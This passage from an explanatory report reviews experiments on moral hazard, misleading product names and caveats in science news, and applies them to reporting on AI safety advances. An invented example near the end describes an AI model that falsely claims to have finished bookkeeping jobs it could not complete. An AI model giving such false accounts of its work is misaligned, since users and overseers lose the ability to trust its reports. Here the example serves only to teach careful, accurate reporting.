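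Suppose reading about carbon removal lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points, and each point of threat adds half a point of support for cutting emissions. The text then indirectly lowers support by 0.1 points. If it also raises support by 0.1 points because people like hearing that something can be done, the total effect is zero. The effect of threat on support is less certain than the effect of the text on threat, because the researchers randomly assigned the texts but not how threatened people felt. News of an AI safety advance could have similar offsetting effects, making people less worried without changing how many of them want regulation.

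University press offices have drawn opposite conclusions from this team's work. In its summary of the 2017 study, EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, asked whether knowing about carbon removal could pose a risk to efforts to cut emissions, and answered "yes". The same four researchers later ran two more experiments to find out whether conflicting results in this field come from differences in how researchers describe the technology. Their results (Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, 2022) were mixed. The University of Michigan's Ford School reported in its headline that discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit support for climate policy.

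#### Spending real money

In Germany, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, measured what people did with real money. Everyone read about climate change, then one group also read about spraying particles into the atmosphere, while another read an equally long text with more about climate change. Each person then received €10 and could keep it or spend some of it on carbon offsets. Each offset cost €1 and paid for cutting 50 kg of carbon dioxide.

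| What people read | People | Average offsets bought |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change only | 243 | 4.00 |
| Climate change and solar geoengineering | 211 | 4.59 |
| A longer text on climate change | 204 | 4.22 |

These averages don't differ significantly. The first two groups differ by 0.59 offsets, with a margin of error of about 0.73, calculated from the published confidence intervals. Geoengineering news could therefore have lowered purchases by at most about 0.14 offsets, or 14 cents, which is good evidence against a large moral hazard effect in this setting.

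The evidence that the news made people buy more offsets is weaker. Merk and colleagues report a significant rise of about 0.8 offsets after adjusting for other factors, but some of those factors come from questions people answered after reading the texts. If the geoengineering text changed how effective people thought offsets were, for example, adjusting for that belief could distort the comparison. The analysis also leaves out nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly because they went too fast or answered "don't know" to an important question.

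Of those who read about geoengineering, 42% said it made them more alarmed about climate change and 3% said less. But people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets, so greater alarm doesn't explain the rise in purchases. Merk and colleagues suggest that people wanted to keep geoengineering from becoming necessary.

#### The largest study

Merk and Wagner ran three experiments that reached about 340,000 Facebook users through ads for a large American environmental group. In the first, in June 2018, some ads sought support for "rational" or "sensible" policy on clean technology, and others used the same wording about solar geoengineering. The two kinds of ad got about the same share of "likes". Significant differences appeared only when the ads attacked "Big Oil" and showed Republican politicians as madmen.

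The second experiment, in 2019, is harder to reconcile with the paper's title. It measured how many people who saw an ad signed up for the group's newsletter:

| Ad | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Carbon removal, with a warning not to be distracted by it | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal, without needing to cut emissions | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
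| Solar geoengineering, with the same warning | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering, without needing to cut emissions | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

Among liberals, each mention of a remedy reduced sign-ups by 36% to 57%. Merk and Wagner call this crowding out in their results, but conclude that the three experiments together show no consistent effect. When they used the same messages to ask for "likes" in the third experiment, only three of the twelve comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and one of those was an increase.

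The overall conclusion seems reasonable, though the sign-ups are a poor measure of whether people still want to cut emissions. Two of the ads asked people to support work on the remedy instead of work on emissions, so someone who cared deeply about emissions had a good reason to scroll past. The ads about remedies also described technologies that most people hadn't heard of, and some people may have lost interest before the end.

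#### Does hearing about a remedy make the problem seem solved?

An experiment on 2,509 Americans in April 2024 came closest to testing this. Some participants read a balanced text about solar geoengineering, including its risks. All participants then said how much they agreed that technology would probably "completely solve" global warming within 50 years without significant cuts in emissions.

Reading a realistic account of the technical remedy weakened people's belief in a technical solution by 0.14 standard deviations. Those who read it were also more likely to think that failing to cut emissions now would mean relying on unproven technologies with harmful consequences. Their support for eight policies to reduce emissions didn't change significantly.

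An exaggerated account of a technical remedy can reduce support for other precautions. In a 2019 experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, Americans became less supportive of cutting emissions after reading a very optimistic description of solar geoengineering, which suggested that people wouldn't have to do much more about climate change. A more moderate description had no such effect.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) measured behaviour through donations and petition clicks in a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. Information about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on support for cutting emissions. In a laboratory game, players even invested more in preventing climate change when they could use geoengineering.

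Expecting other people to become complacent may also cause problems. In another set of games played for money, participants showed no moral hazard, but those who made policy decisions expected it from others and so were reluctant to use geoengineering. An official who assumes that good news about AI will make the public careless might likewise hold back a useful result.

### Names for cars that partly drive themselves

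Like people who use AI agents, drivers who use automation have to decide for themselves how closely to supervise it. For *What's in a Name?*, Teoh (2020), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, surveyed about 2,000 American drivers. He gave them the names of partially automated driving systems, without the makers' names or any description, and asked what would be safe to do while using each one. All of these systems require drivers to keep watching the road.

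Forty-eight percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names, including "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Super Cruise". About 6% thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, versus about 3% for the others. The names led people to overestimate Autopilot and underestimate Cadillac's Super Cruise, which was the system that did allow hands-free driving, on certain highways.

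Many drivers already knew Autopilot from the news, so their answers may partly reflect Tesla's reputation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem by using invented system names in its 2020 study, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. All 90 participants learned about the same system, but one group heard it called "AutonoDrive" in a description that emphasised what it could do, while the other heard it called "DriveAssist" in a description that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility.

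The AutonoDrive group was more likely than the DriveAssist group to overestimate the system and more willing to do distracting things while using it. Yet 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Many people evidently noticed the exaggeration, but the group as a whole still expected too much. The name and the description changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

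Both studies show that people can misjudge what a system will do for them even when the system hasn't changed, though neither shows that a name causes crashes. A company that calls a model its "most aligned yet" may similarly lead users to misjudge whether they need to check its work.

### When a remedy invites complacency

The vaccine study found a clear drop in caution, while most of the geoengineering studies found none. Vaccines and geoengineering differ in several ways, and no single experiment has varied them all, so any explanation for the different results is partly guesswork.

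The remedies differ in how near they seem. The Swedes read that a vaccine was weeks away, while solar geoengineering has no date that people can plan around. Reported AI safety advances seem very near because many of them concern models that people can already use, but this is true only of the specific failure that the developers fixed. For the general problem, the closest thing to a date in the coverage is Bengio's "reasonable number of years".

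The condition with the best evidence is how certain the news sounds, because researchers have varied the wording directly. Raimi's experiment did this, and so did *A call for caution regarding infection‐acquired COVID‐19 immunity*, which compared descriptions of the immunity people get from having had the virus. Average intention to keep distance was 3.98 in the control group and 3.61 in a group that read an incautious description, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. Intentions to wash hands hardly changed, so people seem to have relaxed some precautions and kept others.

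Some AI announcements sound much more certain than others. "A perfect score" sounds as definite as a claim that a vaccine is more than 90% effective, and the trial of the FDA's "breakthrough" label found that even one word can make preliminary evidence sound stronger. But several of the same news reports also mention that alignment remains unsolved, which makes them more like the balanced geoengineering texts.

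People who have to make a remedy work themselves can't relax as easily as people who only have to wait for it. Almost no reader can contribute to alignment research, so this factor should make complacency about AI as likely as it can. However, who provides the remedy can't explain why vaccines made people less careful and geoengineering mostly didn't, since scientists and governments would provide geoengineering too. Distrust of AI companies should also reduce complacency.

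How frightening the remedy is may explain more of the contrast than who provides it. Most people would be glad to have a vaccine, but many dislike the idea of putting acid in the sky. Training a model on better examples sounds harmless, so it is unlikely to alarm anyone. Automated alignment research is an exception because it relies on AI, so the remedy resembles the danger.

By December 2020, Swedes had spent months avoiding friends and cancelling trips, so they had good reason to welcome an excuse to stop. Supporting AI regulation requires almost no sacrifice from an ordinary person, so moral hazard should be weaker in opinion polls. The small, uncertain fall in support for environmental rules after good news about AI's energy use is consistent with this.

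Being careful takes more time for people who use AI at work, because they have to check an agent's output and approve each of its actions. An accountant who reads that the newest models no longer deceive anyone in tests has a welcome reason to stop checking every invoice, even if she still tells pollsters that she wants strict laws. A study of moral hazard in AI should therefore give people a real task with an agent, show some of them a safety announcement first, and count how many of the agent's mistakes they catch.

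Legislators and companies also have reasons to avoid burdensome precautions, and a few of them can do more damage by becoming less careful than millions of newspaper readers can. Merk and colleagues point out that their results don't rule out moral hazard among policymakers or interest groups. A lobbyist who wants to stop a safety bill can cite a reported fix in a committee hearing whether or not the public has heard of it.

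## Whether caveats, better press releases and later corrections help

Journalists and press officers decide how to word a report of a fix, though they can't stop a lobbyist from quoting it. Researchers have tested several ways of wording science news more carefully, mostly in stories about health and official statistics.

### Changing real press releases

Exaggerated press releases tend to go with exaggerated news, but that correlation can't show that better releases would produce better news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a trial to find out. Starting in September 2016, nine British press offices at journals, universities and research funders sent them health-related releases just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each of 312 releases to one of four groups:

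- **Matched wording.** They suggested "may" or "is linked to" for correlations, and kept direct claims such as "raises the risk" for experiments.
- **Explicit statement.** They suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- **Both.**
- **Neither.** They suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or refuse the suggestions. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories based on the releases and compared them in two ways:

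| What the news contained | Researchers suggested the change | They did not | Final release had the feature | It did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

The first two columns compare randomly assigned groups, and only the difference in headlines is statistically significant. Nearly all of that difference came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence. The figure was 49% in the group that received matched wording alone and 52% in the group that received neither.

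The last two columns differ much more, but nobody assigned those releases at random. Careful press officers may also work with careful scientists, whose results may be easier for journalists to report accurately.

The random comparison was weak because the groups ended up with similar releases. Press offices rejected many suggestions, including 59% of those for headlines, and many drafts were already cautious. In the end, 40% of releases in the groups with a suggested statement contained one, compared with 17% in the other groups. If a statement in the release really does put one in 20% of the resulting stories, the expected difference in the news is:

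> (0.40 − 0.17) × 0.20 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

The observed difference was 5 points, which is consistent with journalists copying these statements from press releases, but the margin of error includes zero.

About four in five stories left the statement out, so an AI company that mentions the size of its test model in a press release shouldn't assume that news readers will see that detail.

Cautious wording didn't noticeably reduce news coverage. Journalists covered 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had suggested matched wording. They covered 53% of releases with a suggested statement and 56% of those without one. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, an earlier, non-randomized comparison, found that 63% of releases with a caveat about cause made the news, versus 47% of those without one.

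Press offices can also improve without anyone editing their drafts. In 2014–15, under 10% of their releases on observational studies had an explicit caveat about cause, compared with over 30% of the drafts they sent to the trial. The offices that joined may have been unusually willing to change, and none of them was selling a product. Improvements in newsrooms may also be temporary. Fiscutean and Rosu found that general-interest media expressed more scientific uncertainty early in the COVID-19 pandemic but had returned to their previous level by the time it was declared over.

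### What readers make of a caveat

Some writers leave caveats out because they expect readers to ignore them or get bored. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested both worries in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. In their first experiment, 164 people read nine short science stories. Some stories ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, some added a specific reason, and some had no caveat.

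A general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a specific one lowered them by about 19. Neither changed readers' interest in the stories. In a later experiment, appealing stories scored 10 points higher for interest than dull ones, while caveats changed interest by only 0.2 points.

Another experiment used caveats that made no sense. For example, a story about testosterone and empathy had the "caveat" that testosterone also increased activity in a part of the brain that scientists are debating. This is no reason to doubt the result, but such caveats still made readers think the researchers were less confident, by about 6 points. Ratings didn't fall when the same sentence began "In an exciting development". Readers evidently respond to the signal that a limitation is coming, even if they can't follow the limitation.

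The general warnings that AI reporters tend to keep, such as "alignment remains unsolved", may help. But readers who respond mainly to the presence of a warning may become slightly more cautious about every result, without learning which results deserve caution.

Bott and colleagues also asked 29 journalism students to choose newsworthy press releases in a mock newsroom. Caveats made no detectable difference to their choices. Only 17 of the 323 reasons they gave about releases with caveats concerned the caveat or the need for more research. Experienced editors might be more put off by caveats.

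These experiments don't fully settle whether people ignore caveats. Participants had to click through every part of a story, whereas ordinary readers can stop after the headline. Bott and colleagues also asked how confident the researchers seemed, not whether readers believed the result. The medical trials described earlier did ask about belief, and warnings helped, but even people who read the warnings stayed fairly optimistic about treatments tested only on animals or cells.

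Caution may also limit how widely a story is shared. Researchers who analysed more than two million social media posts about scientific findings and ran an experiment found that people shared uncertain messages less often. A cautious article can therefore interest its readers and still be shared less online than an exaggerated one.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared numbers with words. In one experiment, people read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

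The researchers combined the results of four online experiments, which had 4,249 participants in total. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty:

| How the text stated the uncertainty | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 (could be zero) |
| In words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

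Expressing uncertainty as a range caused almost no loss of trust in the source, while expressing it in words caused a small loss. This may be partly because the words made the number seem much more uncertain. Some loss of trust in the number itself is reasonable, because people who had mistaken an estimate for an exact count should trust it less once they learn it is uncertain.

The finding about ranges held up on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the rate seem slightly more uncertain but didn't measurably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) likewise found, in a survey experiment with 10,519 people, that a range might slightly lower trust in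 a COVID-19 statistic but not in its source.

Adding "estimated" or "around", as reporters often do, did almost nothing to make people see a number as more uncertain. People who saw a range twice as wide didn't rate the number as significantly more uncertain either, probably because they had nothing to compare the range with. A reporter covering AI who gives an error rate with a range should therefore also explain whether the range is wide.

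A numerical range covers only the uncertainty in the measurement, which is rarely the main problem with an alignment result. Researchers can measure very precisely how often a small model cheats and still not know what a large one would do. That kind of uncertainty usually has to be explained in words.

#### When scientists state their own limits

A 2008 experiment by Jakob Jensen suggests that caveats can even increase trust when they come from the scientists who did the research. College students read news articles about cancer research, such as whether lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes, prevents prostate cancer. According to Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, the students found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists pointed out the limits of their own research. When Jensen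 and four colleagues repeated the study in shopping malls, only the journalists gained credibility.

Later results are mixed. Zhang found in *Conflicting health-related scientific evidence in news reports* that hedging didn't change the credibility of scientists or journalists. But in April 2021, Americans who read a hedged article about COVID-19 vaccine research trusted the scientists and the reporting less, and viewed the vaccine less favourably, than those who read an unhedged one. In a German experiment, people trusted a scientist less when he said his own result was "of limited significance". That wording is close to telling people to ignore the study, so the result may not apply to milder caveats.

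Some evidence suggests that caveats make people cynical, but mostly when experts contradict one another. Gretton and Mastroianni cite studies in which conflicting findings about milk, jogging or red meat lowered people's opinion of health research or their trust in scientists. Stating the limits of a single study seems much less harmful. In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues tested four news stories on 1,082 people and found that hedged stories left readers less fatalistic.

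Caveats may make reports harder for anxious readers to understand. In *Simplifying Science*, a thesis on the same question as the 2008 study, Jensen (2007) reports that when uncertainty was included, students with little anxiety about cancer answered more questions correctly, but students with high anxiety answered fewer. The pattern was only marginally significant. If it is real, the people most frightened of AI could learn the least from a carefully qualified report.

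### How far Americans trust AI scientists

Most of these experiments used doctors, academics or government statisticians, and AI researchers start from a worse position. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a randomly recruited panel of American adults to judge scientists on 13 points. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is better:

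| Point | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Walter and colleagues emphasise prudence, and unintended consequences got the lowest score. But the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52). It was much smaller on competence and on catching mistakes. This fits the polls in which Americans doubted AI companies' motives but accepted that the companies do serious science.

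The survey measured views of AI scientists as a whole, so people may think better of those who work on safety. Liberals and conservatives also differed less over AI scientists than over climate scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher in 2025.

Caveats could reduce trust more when people already have little trust in the source. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment on the side effects of an acne drug, in which giving the risk as a range made the messenger less credible. A local doctor could avoid this by giving a narrow range, but a drug company couldn't. If people see AI companies as they see drug companies, caveats may reduce trust in them more than they did for British statisticians. Companies should include the caveats anyway, since a reader who trusts the company a bit less but understands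 the result is better informed.

### When an announced advance fails

A correction reduces belief in a false claim but rarely removes it. In the standard experiment, people read a series of statements about an event, such as a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that gas cylinders in a closet caused the fire, and later that the closet was empty. Many still mention the gas when asked what caused the fire. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect, and *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that it occurs even in people who clearly remember the correction.

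The effect of corrections also fades. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports two experiments in which belief in false headlines dropped after a correction, then gradually rose again. It stayed lower than belief in uncorrected headlines, so the corrections still helped. Corrections that restated both the false and the true details, with labels, had the most lasting effect.

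Who makes the correction also matters. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which people were told about a finding that later research had shown to be invalid. Belief in the finding fell sharply when the journal that had published it also published the failed replication, and when the original researchers admitted they had been wrong. This suggests that an AI company should post a failure on the same page as the original announcement, and that newspapers that covered the advance should also cover its failure.

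Many AI results will never get a clear correction because their shortcomings emerge gradually, as happened with the work on features inside Claude. Journalists could return to a prominent claim after a year and ask whether the method had worked on larger models, even without a new press release.

A cautious first announcement limits the damage if the result later fails to hold up. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave 328 British adults a government announcement that was either certain or uncertain about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, then showed everyone conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell by 0.34 standard deviations more than in the other group. A laboratory that expects to revise its claims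 therefore has a self-interested reason to state their limits early.

The evidence on whether one failure damages trust in a whole field is much weaker. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group complained of missing information. But these people were already hesitant, and people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

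Something similar could happen in AI. If one fix fails, people might dismiss the next one even if it works, which would make it harder to persuade companies or governments to adopt it.

### Advice for AI reporters

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published a list of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism in 2022. They warn reporters against repeating a company's promotional language, treating its staff as neutral sources and playing down limitations. They drew the list from published articles, not from an experiment on readers, so it doesn't measure how much readers would benefit if reporters followed it.

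Some of the advice has been partly tested. The list includes a warning against describing AI as if it acted like a person, but Hou and colleagues found that such language made practically no difference to readers' views. Bott's experiments support the advice about limitations more strongly, although they used stories about health and psychology.

Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* criticises stock phrases such as "a single study showed" and recommends that reporters explain the scientific uncertainty instead. Bott's results only partly support this, because a stock caveat had roughly three quarters of the effect of a specific one. The better argument for specific caveats is that readers can use them to tell a strong result from a weak one.

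Reporters also need sources who are willing to describe AI in unexciting terms. For *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick (2020) interviewed 18 researchers who use AI in health. The researchers worried about sensational coverage and preferred to present AI as an ordinary, uncertain tool, but their audiences weren't always interested in the uncertainty.

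### Rewriting a headline

Here is an invented example of the kind of opening that invites overconfidence:

> **Scientists cure AI of lying**
>
> Researchers have solved one of the most worrying problems in artificial intelligence. A new training method stops AI models from deceiving their users. The breakthrough could keep future systems under human control.

Suppose that the facts behind it are as follows. An AI company called Tarnmoor gave a model bookkeeping jobs that it couldn't complete because files were missing, then asked whether it had finished. Before the new training, the model falsely claimed to have finished in 620 of 2,000 runs. Afterwards it did so in 40 of 2,000. The model has 8 billion parameters, while the one Tarnmoor sells has 400 billion. A reporter could write:

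> **Small AI model makes fewer false claims in company's own tests**
>
> The AI company Tarnmoor has trained a small model to report unfinished work more accurately. The company gave the model bookkeeping jobs that it could not complete, then asked whether it had finished. The model falsely said yes in 31% of runs before the training and 2% afterwards. It is one-fiftieth the size of the model Tarnmoor sells, and the company has not tried the method on the larger one. Methods that work on small models sometimes fail on big ones. On programming jobs, which the training did not cover, the small model made false claims 11% of the time, down from 28%. Tarnmoor did not test for other kinds of deception, and nobody outside the company has repeated the tests.

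The new headline has eleven words, so it should fit in most places. It includes the size of the model and the source of the tests because many people will read only the headline. It also replaces "scientists" with "company", which lets readers apply whatever distrust they have of AI companies.

The rewrite states the result without "may" or "might", because the reporter can say exactly what happened. It also omits the margin of error on the 2% (about 1.4% to 2.6%), which is accurate but might suggest that the true rate for Tarnmoor's products lies in that range, when nobody has measured that rate. The sentence about small models matters more, because readers who don't know the field can't be expected to guess why size is a limitation.

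The rewritten opening is more than three times as long as the original, so an editor may want to cut it. The programming result could move further down, but the model's size and the fact that Tarnmoor ran the tests should stay near the top. If the headline also has to be shorter, "Company cuts false claims in small AI model" still gives the source, the failure and the size.
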